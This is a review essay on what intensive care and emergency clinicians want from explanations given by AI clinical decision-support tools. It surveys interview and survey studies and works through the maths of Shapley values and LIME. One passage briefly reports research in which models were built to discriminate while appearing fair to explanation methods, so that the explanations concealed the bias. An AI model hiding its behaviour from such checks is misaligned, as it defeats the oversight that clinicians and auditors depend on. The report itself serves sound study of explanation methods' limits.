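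Staff wanted to see the typical patient's risk next to the child's own, since a predicted risk of 40% is more alarming if the typical risk is 2%. They also wanted to see how the risk had changed over time, because a child whose risk has been high for days may be less worrying than one whose lower risk has just risen. They wanted the measurements behind the prediction too. For example, if the chart's main reason was that creatinine had risen more than 0.35 above its lowest value, they needed to see the lowest value, the current value and the size of the rise to interpret this. Plots of the raw data also helped them spot measurement errors.

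Some reasons were misleading to anyone who didn't know how the patient was being treated. A low score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates how well a patient responds, usually points to brain damage, but a sedated and paralysed child also scores low simply because of the drugs. If the model raises the child's predicted risk because of that score, the explanation may describe the model accurately, but the nurse will be right to ignore it.

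Staff in Bristol made many of the same points without seeing any tool. For *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024) spoke with three resident doctors and four nurses from one ICU, in two group sessions of about 35 minutes each. Much of the discussion was about when a patient is well enough to leave the unit. "It's all about the trend", one doctor said. A nurse pointed out that a blood pressure of 120 over 80 is normal for most people but quite abnormal for some. Another nurse would be slower to discharge a patient who had already returned to intensive care three or four times, even if all the measurements were right.

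The group also described information that never reaches a computer. They said a doctor has to stand at the end of the bed and look at the patient, and that someone with delirium may have good measurements and still need a nurse nearby all the time. In Zurich, a senior physician similarly objected that the tool "cannot see, hear, or touch the patient", and a junior doctor wished staff could enter what they found on examination.

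If so much of what clinicians know is missing from the tool, a list of the inputs it lacked may be as useful as a list of those that mattered most. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, Zerlik and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface, designed in Dresden, that includes such a list for a tool that recommends ventilator settings. Future users had earlier chosen from 17 kinds of explanation. The first screen shows the recommendation alongside how certain the tool is and a warning when a patient's values are highly unusual. A second screen, for those who want more, shows which values were available, how much each one counted, and simplified rules that approximate the calculation.

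Clinicians in Bristol and Pittsburgh had also asked for a short summary with the supporting detail behind it. The Bristol doctors suggested arranging the summary by organ system, which is how they think about patients. The tool might then show that "this patient is being held up by brain and cardiovascular". This arrangement would suit a discharge decision, where several problems have to clear up before the patient can leave, but would be less help with an alarm about the next ten minutes.

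### Warnings that staff can use

Explaining a prediction does not make it useful. *Tell me something interesting* (Eini-Porat, Amir and colleagues, 2022) found that the events clinicians wanted predicted, and how far ahead they wanted them predicted, differed from what developers usually build models to do. How much warning is useful depends on what staff can do with it.

In *Clinical problem selection for machine learning-based clinical decision support*, Vinnakota, Hodgman and Ehrmann (2026) describe an invented case in which a tool warns that a patient recovering from septic shock will need a breathing tube within 48 hours, but he looks well when a doctor examines him. Even if the tool is almost never wrong, she can do little, because staff already check his vital signs every hour, he does not need more help with breathing yet, and extra tests would probably not change anyone's mind.

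Vinnakota and colleagues see the opposite problem with predictions that are too easy. For example, a tool might flag a badly placed breathing tube on an X-ray, which staff can see for themselves within minutes. They still have to check the alert, and the tool's first obvious mistake will confirm their doubts about it.

An explanation might help the doctor in the first case decide how to act. Barda and colleagues argue that a provider who receives a prediction of death can intervene only if she knows why the model made it. If the warning about the breathing tube came with the reason that the patient had retained several litres of fluid, the doctor could treat that. But this holds only if the reason is a cause of the predicted outcome, and the Zurich team warned that the reasons its own tool gives may not be causes.

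Clinicians disagree about whether a tool should recommend an action. A Bristol doctor was "really uncomfortable being recommended an action by the system". The Bristol group thought staff would be more likely to accept the same advice as a set of options than as an instruction, but the doctor feared that a list of three options would stop people from thinking of a fourth. By contrast, a physician in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Schwartz, George and colleagues, 2022) wanted a rule stating what to do above a certain score.

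Schwartz and colleagues interviewed eight nurses, eight physicians and a physician assistant. Unlike the other groups, these 17 clinicians had used a live tool, for between one and six months, and none worked in intensive care. Although the tool ran in some ICUs, their views may not apply there. The tool, called CONCERN, warns of deterioration by marking each patient green, yellow or red. It bases its prediction on nurses' records, including how often they write notes and take vital signs, because nurses tend to record more when a patient worries them.

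### Profession and seniority

Nurses and doctors use explanations for different purposes, though the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. In Pittsburgh, doctors wanted help ranking patients and assessing their condition, and liked displays they could explore. Nurses preferred simple, fixed displays. They wanted to know what had changed and what to do about it, and to have information that would justify calling a doctor.

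Clinicians in other studies expressed this last wish too. A nurse in the CONCERN study imagined using a patient's red score as evidence that the team needed to intervene. A junior doctor in Australia expected such tools to become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because people trust data in black and white more than someone's gut feeling. For a worried nurse, part of an explanation's purpose is to get a reluctant doctor to listen.

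In Dresden, the four ICU nurses found the second screen too detailed, while the four doctors found it useful. Jung and colleagues conclude that the need for explanations depends on the role. But the doctors belonged to a research group involved in the project and had seen earlier presentations of explanation designs, while the nurses were new to the project and needed a longer introduction to AI. The difference may therefore reflect the participants' familiarity with the project and with AI rather than their role. In Barda and colleagues' study, staff who knew more about predictive models also wanted more information about how the model was built, whatever their profession.

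In the Zurich survey, profession, gender and years of experience together explained less than 2% of the variation in how strongly people intended to use the tool. However, the average intention was 6.4 out of 7, which left little room for differences between groups. Schwartz and colleagues found that nurses and prescribers had largely similar views, except that only nurses worried about whether they were documenting correctly for the tool. Some nurses had changed what they wrote, or said they would, so that the score would match their own impression.

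In *Nurses' Experiences With Artificial Intelligence*, another study of ICU nurses, participants saw possible uses for AI in alerts and in reviewing information. They insisted that training, human oversight and professional judgement stay central.

The evidence on seniority is mostly senior staff's opinions of their juniors. Two of the 14 Australians linked the need for explanations to experience. The one Rahman and colleagues quote is a senior nurse, who called junior staff "the ones who need the explanations". Only three juniors took part. Because of staffing problems, the Bristol study included no consultants, the senior specialists who lead the team. Participants in the CONCERN study had been in the profession for about five years on average. No study on this list compared juniors and seniors who saw the same explanation.

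It is still plausible that junior doctors need explanations most. A junior doctor may learn from seeing which signs led to a warning, while a senior one mostly needs the reasons when the tool surprises her. But if an explanation is useful because doctors can compare it with their own judgement, junior doctors are the least able to make that comparison. They may mistake a strange reason for a medical fact, where a senior doctor could dismiss it.

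### Demands that recur and demands found once

The table sorts the demands by where they came up. The Australian figures show how many of the 14 participants raised each point.

| Demand | Where it came up |
|---|---|
| Reasons that fit the clinician's own view of the patient | Australia (12), Zurich, Pittsburgh, Massachusetts (CONCERN) |
| Trends instead of single values | Australia (10), Pittsburgh, Bristol |
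| History, treatment and other context | Australia (9), Zurich, Pittsburgh, Bristol |
| A short explanation, with detail on request | Australia (7), Pittsburgh, Bristol, Dresden |
| A statement of certainty | Australia (6), Dresden |
| A recommended action | Wanted by some in Massachusetts, unwelcome to a doctor in Bristol |
| Grouping by organ system | Bristol |
| Usual risk shown beside the patient's own | Pittsburgh |
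| A place to enter examination findings | Zurich |

Whether clinicians say they want a certainty score depends heavily on what interviewers ask. Nobody in the CONCERN study asked for one, or for any other measure of accuracy, though participants thought it would help once the interviewer raised it. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that the Toronto clinicians wanted a score because they were discussing an imaginary tool, while people with a real tool compare its output with their own impression of the patient. A simpler explanation is that the Toronto interviewers asked directly about the model's confidence. The Dresden study also raised certainty itself, as one item on a list.

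The same demands may also recur because the studies resemble one another. Rahman and colleagues adapted most of their questions from Schwartz and colleagues, so agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be. Researchers also tended to talk to people they knew. The Pittsburgh team recruited through one author's professional contacts, and the Australian team began with current and former collaborators. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of 16 papers on hospital staff's views, rated most of them as high quality but found that only Schwartz and colleagues had properly described the relationship between researchers and participants.

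*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 57 American clinicians, most of them from ICUs. Forty-five agreed that understanding AI's outputs increases their trust, but only 27 agreed that AI gives reliable insights. Forty-three would trust AI's recommendations for a stable patient on an ordinary ward, but only 25 would for a critically ill patient in an ICU. The survey asked about AI in general, so these answers may reflect clinicians' confidence in their own judgement as much as their views of any particular tool.

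### Trusting only what one already believes

Clinicians in these studies most often wanted predictions to agree with their own view, and this is also the most troublesome demand. CONCERN users trusted the tool more when its colour matched their impression of the patient and less when it did not. One nurse said her trust would suffer if she had "a patient I was concerned about, and they were a green". In Zurich, clinicians could trust a plausible result without understanding how the model had reached it.

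A tool can change a decision only when its prediction differs from the clinician's judgment. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 16 of the 65 sepsis alerts are correct. Suppose the doctor already suspects sepsis in ten of those 16 patients, and in five of the 49 who do not have it.

| | Doctor already suspects sepsis | Doctor does not suspect it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 10 | 6 |
| False alerts | 5 | 44 |
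| Share correct | 67% | 12% |

With experience, this doctor will learn to trust the tool's alerts when she agrees with them and to doubt them when she doesn't. This is reasonable, because the alerts she agrees with are right far more often. But she would have treated those ten patients anyway. The tool can help only with the six she had not suspected, and she now has good reason to ignore those alerts. Her trust is fairly well calibrated, but the tool isn't helping her patients.

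An explanation would be useful only if it helped her with the 50 alerts in the right-hand column. If it led her to look again at 15 of them, including those for five of the six patients with sepsis, one second look in three would find a case. An explanation that she accepts only when it matches her view will not prompt these second looks. It will make her more confident about the ten patients she was already treating and the five she is treating by mistake.

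The CONCERN study raises a version of the same problem. If nurses write more notes until the score turns the colour they expect, it will match their judgement more often, and they will probably trust it more. The score will then give them no information beyond what they entered, though it might still help them convince a doctor.

Bienefeld and colleagues cite a sepsis warning system whose alerts had to be delayed until patients showed symptoms, because clinicians trusted it only then. The delay defeated most of the purpose of an early warning. They identify the general danger as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks.

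Clinicians do not always dismiss a tool that contradicts them. Four of the Australian interviewees said that a plausible explanation could challenge their view as well as reinforce it, and a senior doctor among them "would have to rethink". Some CONCERN users treated the colour as one piece of information among many. They checked the patient's record when they saw an unexpected yellow or red, and saw no harm in a false alarm. A Bristol doctor said an alert would prompt a search for something missed, but would not be enough to act on alone.

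An explanation is probably more persuasive when it tells the clinician something she did not know. The Bristol staff admitted that they miss things, such as an abnormal blood test, a drug someone has given or an earlier infection. An explanation that points to one of these can change a doctor's mind quickly, because she can look it up and already knows what it means. At other times the clinician knows the fact but doubts that it matters, as the junior doctor in Zurich did with the white blood cells. She cannot settle that doubt at the bedside, because it takes a study of many patients to show whether the link is real.

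Bienefeld and colleagues propose that tools should support both uses, for example by searching for new patterns in research and relying on established knowledge for urgent decisions at the bedside. They also propose training clinicians to switch between the two attitudes. Separating the uses would probably make bedside tools easier to trust, but a new pattern, even a real one, could not help patients until researchers had confirmed it.

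## What emergency staff say, and how their needs differ from intensive care

Researchers usually show ICU staff a prototype, but they have mostly asked emergency staff whether AI triage would help, what worries them about it and whether they would use it. Few have asked them what an explanation should contain. Only one of the 16 papers in the review *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* names an emergency department as its setting. That paper also covered critical care units, and the review does not separate the answers by department.

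The ethics literature also has little direct evidence from emergency staff. *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare* (Lim, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 papers, 29 of which mentioned explainability or transparency, often briefly. Only seven of the 33 gathered opinions, and the people questioned included parents, policymakers and radiologists. Most of the evidence on emergency staff therefore comes from single questions in general surveys and from remarks that nurses and doctors made while discussing other topics.

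### Nurses who already use AI triage

The survey most informative about explanations comes from Shanghai. In *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*, Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026) questioned triage nurses in nine EDs that had installed the same tool. The tool takes vital signs from the hospital's computer system, analyses the patient's complaint and recommends an urgency level from I to IV, with some supporting information. The nurse can overrule it and remains responsible for the decision. Of 196 eligible nurses, 162 gave usable answers, and all of them had used the tool for at least three months.

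The nurses rated three statements on each topic, using a seven-point scale. The topics included perceived explainability (whether the tool gives clear, understandable reasons for its recommendation), whether the tool fits the work of triage, and psychological safety (whether a nurse feels able to question or overrule the tool, or report a concern about it, without being blamed). Jiang and colleagues then estimated how strongly the ratings on each topic were associated with the nurses' general attitude to the tool.

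Among nurses who gave the same answers about fit and psychological safety, those who rated the tool's explainability one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance of an answer from the average) had attitudes that were on average 0.39 standard deviations more favourable. The equivalent coefficients were 0.48 for fit and 0.40 for psychological safety. Together the three topics accounted for 57% of the differences in attitude. Based on the published effect sizes, the other two alone would account for about 43%. Nurses with more favourable attitudes also tended to have a stronger intention to keep using the tool, with a coefficient of 0.63.

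Nurses who find the reasons understandable also tend to like the tool. Across the 162 nurses, ratings of fit, safety and explainability were nearly unrelated, which suggests that nurses who liked the tool were not simply giving it high marks for everything.

The survey cannot show that better explanations would improve nurses' attitudes. All nine hospitals used the same tool, so the nurses presumably rated much the same explanations, and the differences in their ratings came mostly from the nurses themselves. Some may have had better training or more patience with the tool. Nurses who liked the tool because it was often right may also have come to find its explanations clearer. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to change the explanations in some departments but not others.

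The ratings also measure how clear the reasons seemed, and a clear reason can be wrong. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on the tool's accuracy or on how often nurses overruled it. Their survey measures something close to trust, but not how much nurses relied on the tool.

The psychological safety result deserves as much attention as the explainability result, because psychological safety matters about as much in the model and takes up no screen space. A nurse who understands why the tool chose level III but disagrees still needs to feel free to choose level II.

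*Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* reports similar findings from interviews with 18 triage nurses, ten of whom had used AI triage, at two hospitals in the same city. The prepared questions covered accuracy, ease of use and the conditions for introducing such a system, but not explanations. One nurse still said "we do not know what its judgment logic is", and added that nurses could use the system with confidence only once this was clear. Another asked who would be responsible if she followed the system and the patient was treated too late.

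A third nurse described entering one patient's details while windows kept popping up. By the time she finished, five or six people were queuing. Adding an explanation to a triage screen could make such delays worse.

### Emergency physicians and clinical leaders

For *Perceptions and knowledge of machine learning for paediatric related decision support* (2026), Leonard, Lyttle and colleagues surveyed one clinical leader, nearly always a consultant, at each of 65 British and Irish hospitals that provide emergency care for children. Fifty-six agreed that trust in machine-learning tools depends on explainability, though only seven had such a tool at their site.

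The same survey suggests that poor explanations hold hospitals back less than a lack of skilled people or good data. Of the 52 leaders who said their sites had no machine-learning tools, 36 agreed that a lack of skilled people was a reason, 29 that their electronic data were insufficient or poor, and 19 that the tools' explanations were underdeveloped. The respondents were also still learning the subject. After a three-and-a-half-minute video on the basic concepts, 27 of all 65 changed their answers about how well they understood them.

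Emergency doctors elsewhere have little more experience with AI. In *Early Insights Among Emergency Medicine Physicians on Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 658 members of the American College of Emergency Physicians, 22% used AI-assisted decision support. The respondents were about 2% of the membership and were probably more interested in AI than other members.

Clinicians' answers varied more in interviews than in the British survey. An emergency physician interviewed by Darla and colleagues would accept a neural network but said it "needs to at least make logical sense". The 2024 study *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* interviewed clinicians about AI that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Most did not much mind how the AI reached a reading if its accuracy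 was high. They said nobody has time in an emergency to reason about a computer's output, and one remarked, "I actually want to know less". A few did want reasons, partly to learn where the algorithm was weak.

These answers are more consistent than they seem. A doctor who doubts a tool's ECG reading can look at the tracing, but she has no similar way to check a triage tool's estimate that a patient has a 30% chance of needing intensive care. She will not know whether that estimate was reasonable until hours later, if at all. It makes sense for doctors to want reasons mainly for outputs they cannot check directly. This is a guess about why the two groups differ, since no researcher has presented both kinds of tool to the same doctors.

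*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) is the study that comes closest to asking emergency doctors what a display should contain. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues worked with a children's hospital in Washington on a tool for the first minutes of treating badly injured children, when a team must decide whether a child needs a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Most of the 19 emergency and surgical physicians they surveyed wanted to see the recommended intervention, the probability that the child would need it, and the patient information the model had used. The last item only requires listing the model's inputs, not estimating how much each one contributed to the prediction.

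After trying the displays, clinicians disagreed about the recommendations. Some liked being able to check their own decision against one, while others thought the recommendations lacked nuance and could bias them.

### Six differences, unequally supported

The table compares what emergency and intensive care staff need. A difference counts as well supported if measurements or several independent studies confirm it, and as supported by a few voices if the evidence comes from a handful of interviewees or from only one of the two settings. The rest are only plausible.

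| Point | Intensive care | Emergency department | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff already know | Diagnosis, treatment, many hours of measurements | A complaint, a few vital signs, some history | Well supported |
| Decision the tool serves | What has changed and what to do about it | Whom to see next | Well supported for triage tools |
| Explanation that fits | Trends, with treatment and context | A few reasons, readable at a glance | A few voices |
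| Who must be persuaded | A reluctant doctor, or another team | Whoever later asks why a patient waited | A few voices |
| Time to act | Minutes to many hours | Three to five minutes at triage, often longer afterwards | Only plausible |
| Cost of a false alert | A check on a patient nearby | Other patients' places in the queue | Only plausible |

Staff in both departments describe the first difference, which comes from how the departments work and affects what an explanation can add. An ICU nurse mostly notices information the tool lacks, such as the sedative that explains a patient's low coma score. A triage nurse may learn something from the tool, because it can search a medical record she has no time to open.

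The table simplifies triage. *Unravelling emergency department triage in everyday practice* (2026), an observational study of three Danish EDs, found that staff kept adjusting and negotiating triage rather than making a single standardised classification. An explanation given only on arrival may therefore be out of date when a nurse reconsiders the patient an hour later. The trauma doctors in Washington work in an ED, but they are deciding what to do for the child in front of them, which is closer to an ICU decision.

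The evidence that ICU clinicians want explanations to show trends is solid, since this came up in Australia, Pittsburgh and Bristol. The evidence on what emergency clinicians want comes from four who were interviewed in Toronto and from indirect sources. Mastrianni and colleagues mention earlier work in which researchers offered doctors published medical studies to support an AI's suggestion, and emergency physicians worried about the time it would take to read them.

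Even in intensive care, the best comparison doesn't settle which kind of explanation fits. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed 39 nurses and physicians from critical care and hospital medicine three kinds of explanation for the same predictions of deterioration. Feature importance increased trust and understanding the most. But counterfactual explanations, which the Toronto researchers had ruled out for the ICU when time is very short, also increased both. The survey took 48 minutes on average and covered five invented patients, so participants had more time than clinicians have in either department. Nobody has run the same comparison with emergency staff.

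The Pittsburgh ICU nurses wanted grounds for calling a doctor, while the Shanghai triage nurse asked who would be responsible if something went wrong. Both remarks are about having something to show another person, but the ICU nurses need it immediately and the triage nurse may need it weeks later.

How much time clinicians have for an explanation seems to depend more on the decision than on the department. The interviews do not support the common assumption that emergency and intensive care staff differ in this respect. ICU staff in Pittsburgh also said they had no time for a display that needed much interaction. They have less time to respond to a cardiac arrest alarm than a triage nurse has to assess most patients in a waiting room, while emergency staff can discuss at length a patient who has been in a cubicle for hours.

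Suppose an emergency triage tool wrongly moves one patient ahead of six others, and seeing her takes 15 minutes. Each of the six waits 15 minutes longer, 90 minutes in total, and one of them may be seriously ill. In the ICU, a false alert takes a few minutes of someone's time at the bedside and makes that person somewhat less willing to go next time. This comparison is based on reasoning and not on staff reports, because no study has asked staff in both settings to weigh these effects.

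Some of the remaining difference may come from who was studied. The emergency evidence comes largely from nurses in Shanghai and consultants in Britain and Ireland, while the ICU evidence comes from a mix of professions in Europe, Australia and North America. At least one finding is common to both settings. Mastrianni and colleagues cite a study in which some intensive care and emergency physicians preferred a tool that brings information together to one that gives a risk score, because a score could challenge their authority.

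### One patient in both places

Mrs Adler, the invented patient with the cough, arrives at the ED at nine in the morning. She is 71, her oxygen level is 92%, and her pulse is a reassuring 82. The triage nurse would put her at level 3. The tool recommends level 2. The nurse does not know that Mrs Adler takes a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart, though the hospital's records list it. A useful explanation would be about this long:

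> Level 2 suggested. Oxygen 92%, age 71, cough. Pulse may look falsely normal: she takes a beta blocker. No blood tests yet.

The nurse can repeat the oxygen reading, ask about the drug and make up her mind. The sentence about the pulse is the most valuable, and a feature-importance explanation would probably leave it out. A list of contributions would show that a normal pulse had lowered Mrs Adler's score. That may describe the model accurately, but it would reassure the nurse for a bad reason.

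By the next morning Mrs Adler is in the ICU with pneumonia and sepsis. She is breathing extra oxygen and receiving noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. At six o'clock a tool that predicts deterioration within eight hours raises an alert:

> Her risk is 58, up from 30 at midnight (20 is typical for this unit). Her breathing rate has risen from 22 to 30, although her oxygen was increased from 40% to 60%. Her blood pressure is steady, but she is on twice as much noradrenaline. The prediction does not include today's chest X-ray or findings at the bedside.

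The triage message would tell the patient's ICU nurse nothing new, because the nurse has known about the beta blocker and the pneumonia since the evening. The ICU message could not be used at triage, because it relies on a comparison with midnight and triage staff have no data from then. Both messages combine requests that staff made in different studies, and no clinician has tried them.

Suppose reading and thinking about the triage message takes 20 seconds of the four minutes a nurse has for each patient. Over 60 patients that comes to 20 minutes, enough to triage five more people. The delay is acceptable if the messages change the right decisions, but a nurse will not keep reading them if they only repeat what she has just typed in. One remedy would be to show the reasons only when the tool's assessment differs from hers.

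### Explanations when time is short

Some ethicists doubt that explanations belong in urgent care. Wabro, Herrmann and Winkler (2025) question the general call for them in *When time is of the essence* (*Journal of Medical Ethics*), and Wabro (2024) explains why in a shorter piece, *Could XAI harm patients in time-sensitive environments?* Explanation methods make errors, and finding an error takes careful analysis that a doctor or surgeon often has no time for in an urgent case. The clinician may then act on a faulty explanation and, in an extreme case, the patient comes to harm. A well-designed opaque tool may therefore be ethically preferable to a poorly designed one that explains its output.

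The conclusion compares a good opaque tool with a bad explained one, so it doesn't show which is better when both are good. The argument also drew on interviews with software engineers who work in cardiology, not clinicians. But the clinicians who discussed ECGs said much the same about emergencies. Lim and colleagues similarly suggest that emergency staff may care only about information that affects what they do next, and that irrelevant detail could get in their way. If a model used hair colour as a stand-in for something else, knowing this would not help anyone treat the patient.

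Extra information does not always slow clinicians down, though. Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 surgeons, physicians and other senior clinicians 12 simulated trauma cases with a time limit. Depending on the case, participants had no help, a summary of the important patient information, or the summary and a recommendation. They decided correctly more often with the summary and recommendation than with no help, although some recommendations were wrong. The summary alone made no significant difference. Neither display made decisions slower. But the displays summarised the patient rather than explaining a model, and the researchers had simulated the AI. The experiment shows that clinicians can take in a well-designed screen under pressure. It provides little evidence about whether they would notice a faulty explanation, which is Wabro's main worry.

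The usual reply to the argument is that clinicians have to answer for what they do. Herrmann, Wabro and Winkler (2024) discuss this connection themselves in *Percentages and reasons*, where they say that the output should be explainable to the physician, who also bears the final responsibility. The Shanghai nurse who asked about blame was making the same point from the clinician's side. So was a senior doctor in the British interview study *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, who asked about an alert with no visible logic, "how do I explain that to my patient?"

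A tool's overall accuracy does not show a clinician whether to follow it when they disagree. Defenders of opaque tools could argue that accuracy is still a reason to trust them, since doctors act on blood tests without knowing the chemistry, and "this tool is right 85% of the time" is something one can say to a patient or a court. But suppose a nurse and a triage tool each assess 1,000 patients. They agree on 850 and are right about 780 of those. Of the other 150, the tool is right about 70, the nurse about 65, and neither about 15. The tool is right 85% of the time overall, but less than half the time when it contradicts the nurse. She needs the second figure to decide whether to give way, and hospitals can calculate it only if they record every disagreement and what happened to the patient.

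Good validation is also hard to get. *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools* (2025) describes a Singaporean tool that estimates ED patients' risk of death. It predicted well in two studies of past records. The researchers then decided that a randomised trial before introducing it was not feasible, because the tool's interaction with clinical judgement complicated the blinded part of the trial. They looked to evaluate it during use instead. A hospital that relies on validated accuracy instead of explanations should be sure that the tool is accurate. *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making* recommends explanations that are useful without being complete, along with thorough testing in real clinics, which it notes takes time.

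Accountability may not always require an explanation at the moment of decision. Lim and colleagues point out that ethics and law already excuse people somewhat when they act under great pressure and uncertainty, which weakens the accountability argument for explanations during a resuscitation. The argument is weakened less for triage, where a nurse has a few minutes and the patient may then wait for hours. In either case, clinicians must give some of their reasons later, when a family or an investigator asks. The tool could store the reasons for its prediction and show them only on request, which would take none of the nurse's time. Those stored reasons would be evidence of what the tool did, so their accuracy would matter a great deal.

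## Whether explanation methods can supply what clinicians ask for

Software can store a reason with every prediction, but the reason is only as accurate as the method that computed it. Researchers have built methods for most of what the Toronto clinicians wanted. Each method computes a precisely defined quantity, but that quantity often differs slightly from what the clinician had in mind, and a doctor who sees only the finished chart cannot tell.

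### Dividing a score among its inputs

Many feature-importance charts, including the bar chart in the Zurich prototype, show Shapley values. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among its players according to what each contributed. In a risk tool, the players are the patient's measurements, and the winnings are the gap between this patient's predicted risk and the average prediction. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the formula, which in slightly adapted notation is:

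Shapley value of input i = sum, over every group S of the other inputs, of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S plus i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the group S, and v(S) is the model's prediction when it has only the inputs in S. The last bracket is the change in the prediction when input i is added to S. The factorials (3! means 3 × 2 × 1) weight the groups so that the total equals the average change over every order in which the inputs could be added.

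Suppose a tool starts from a baseline risk of 10%. One patient has a raised lactate and a raised base deficit, which measures how much acid has built up in the blood. These are two signs of the same problem. Either one lifts the risk by 30 points, but together they also lift it by only 30. The patient's low blood pressure adds 10 points, so the prediction is 50%. Three inputs can arrive in six orders:

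| Order of arrival | Lactate | Base deficit | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate, base deficit, pressure | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Lactate, pressure, base deficit | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Pressure, lactate, base deficit | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Base deficit, lactate, pressure | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Base deficit, pressure, lactate | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Pressure, base deficit, lactate | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 15 | 15 | 10 |

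The three values add up to 40 percentage points, the gap between 10% and 50%. A simpler method removes one input at a time and records how far the prediction falls. Removing either the lactate or the base deficit leaves the risk at 50%, because the two carry the same information. Removing the blood pressure lowers it to 40%. The contributions of the lactate, base deficit and blood pressure are therefore 0, 0 and 10 points.

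For the same patient and the same 50% prediction, a chart of Shapley values puts the blood results first, while a chart made by removing one input at a time shows blood pressure as the only input that counts. Neither chart is wrong. Removal measures how much the prediction would change if one input disappeared and the rest stayed, whereas Shapley values average an input's contribution over every combination of the other inputs.

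Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, compare removal and the Shapley method for whole populations instead of single patients and find that correlated inputs distort both. If the outcome depends on only one input and nine others are perfect copies of it, removal gives that input zero and the Shapley method gives it a tenth of the credit. An input that the outcome does not depend on can still receive a large Shapley value if it is a copy of inputs that matter. They conclude that no measure is perfect, and recommend a modified form of removal because it is simpler.

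Correlated inputs are normal in hospital data, so this problem arises in practice. If the hospital adds a third test for the same acid problem, and any one of the three is enough to raise the risk by 30 points, each test gets 10 points, the same as blood pressure. With a fourth test, each gets 7.5, and blood pressure moves to the top of the chart although nothing about the patient or the prediction has changed. Kumar and colleagues prove that a redundant input can also change the value assigned to an unrelated input when the inputs interact. One remedy is to treat the related tests as a single item, which gives 30 points for acid and 10 for blood pressure. This is close to the grouping by organ system that the Bristol doctors suggested, but someone has to choose the groups.

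Computing v(S) also requires choosing how to fill in missing inputs, since most models cannot run without them. The software can draw the missing values from patients in general, but then it may run the model on combinations that hardly ever occur, such as a very high lactate with a normal base deficit. The model's predictions for such patients still affect the chart, even though it learned little about them. Kumar and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers exploited this by building models that discriminated against real people but behaved fairly on the artificial combinations, so the explanations did not reveal the discrimination.

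The software can instead draw the missing values from patients who resemble this one on the known measurements. An input the model never uses may then receive credit because it is correlated with one the model does use. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) defends the method by arguing that every way of measuring importance faces this choice when inputs are correlated. That seems right, but the doctor looking at the chart doesn't know which choice the developers made.

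### Why a contribution is not a treatment target

A chart that gives the base deficit 15 points can mislead a doctor into expecting that correcting it would lower the risk by 15 points. If the doctor gives the patient bicarbonate, which neutralises acid, and the base deficit returns to normal, the score stays at 50% because the lactate is still high. If the lactate returned to normal too, the score would fall to 20%, but the patient would be safer only if the treatment had dealt with whatever was raising the lactate. Like the Zurich tool, the model learned only which measurements occur with the illness.

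Changing an input in the direction its Shapley value seems to suggest can even move the model's score the wrong way. Kumar and colleagues use a model with one input, x, and a score of 2 − (x − 1)², where x is 0 on average. Someone with x = 1 scores 2, against an average score of 0, so the Shapley value of x is +2. Any change in x would lower this person's score, because 2 is the highest the model can give, but the positive Shapley value might lead them to conclude that a higher x would raise it.

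Counterfactual explanations avoid that error because they show what the model would predict after a change, but they are also easier to mistake for advice. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) describes a study in which ten clinicians read statements such as "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%".

Some mathematical results also give reason to doubt that contributions are a good guide even to the model. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs cases in which an input that is irrelevant to the prediction gets a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers all methods with two properties: the contributions add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline, and the explanation of two models added together is the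 sum of their explanations. Shapley methods have both properties. The theorems show that, for reasonably flexible models, using such methods to infer how the model behaves can be no better than random guessing.

The theorems show that this can happen, but not how often it does with real hospital models. The practical advice is still useful, which is to decide what one wants to know and then rerun the model with the inputs changed. In the worked case, three extra runs are enough to give a doctor more information than either chart. The risk is 50% without the lactate, 50% without the base deficit, and 20% without both.

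### How often methods disagree

LIME, another widely used method, makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's data, runs the model on each, fits a simple weighted sum to the results, and presents the weights as the explanation. Because the alterations are random, two runs on the same patient can give different weights.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists in American technology and finance companies who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that they disagreed. Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement on four real datasets with six methods. One of their measures, feature agreement, is the share of inputs that two explanations have in common among their top k:

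feature agreement = (inputs in both top-k lists) / k

In the worked case, agreement between the two methods is 0 when only the top input is compared (k = 1), because one method ranks a blood result first and the other ranks blood pressure first. Agreement is 1 when the top three are compared (k = 3), because both lists contain the same three inputs. A tool that shows only the top few reasons, as clinicians generally prefer, is therefore more exposed to disagreement between methods than one that shows a long list.

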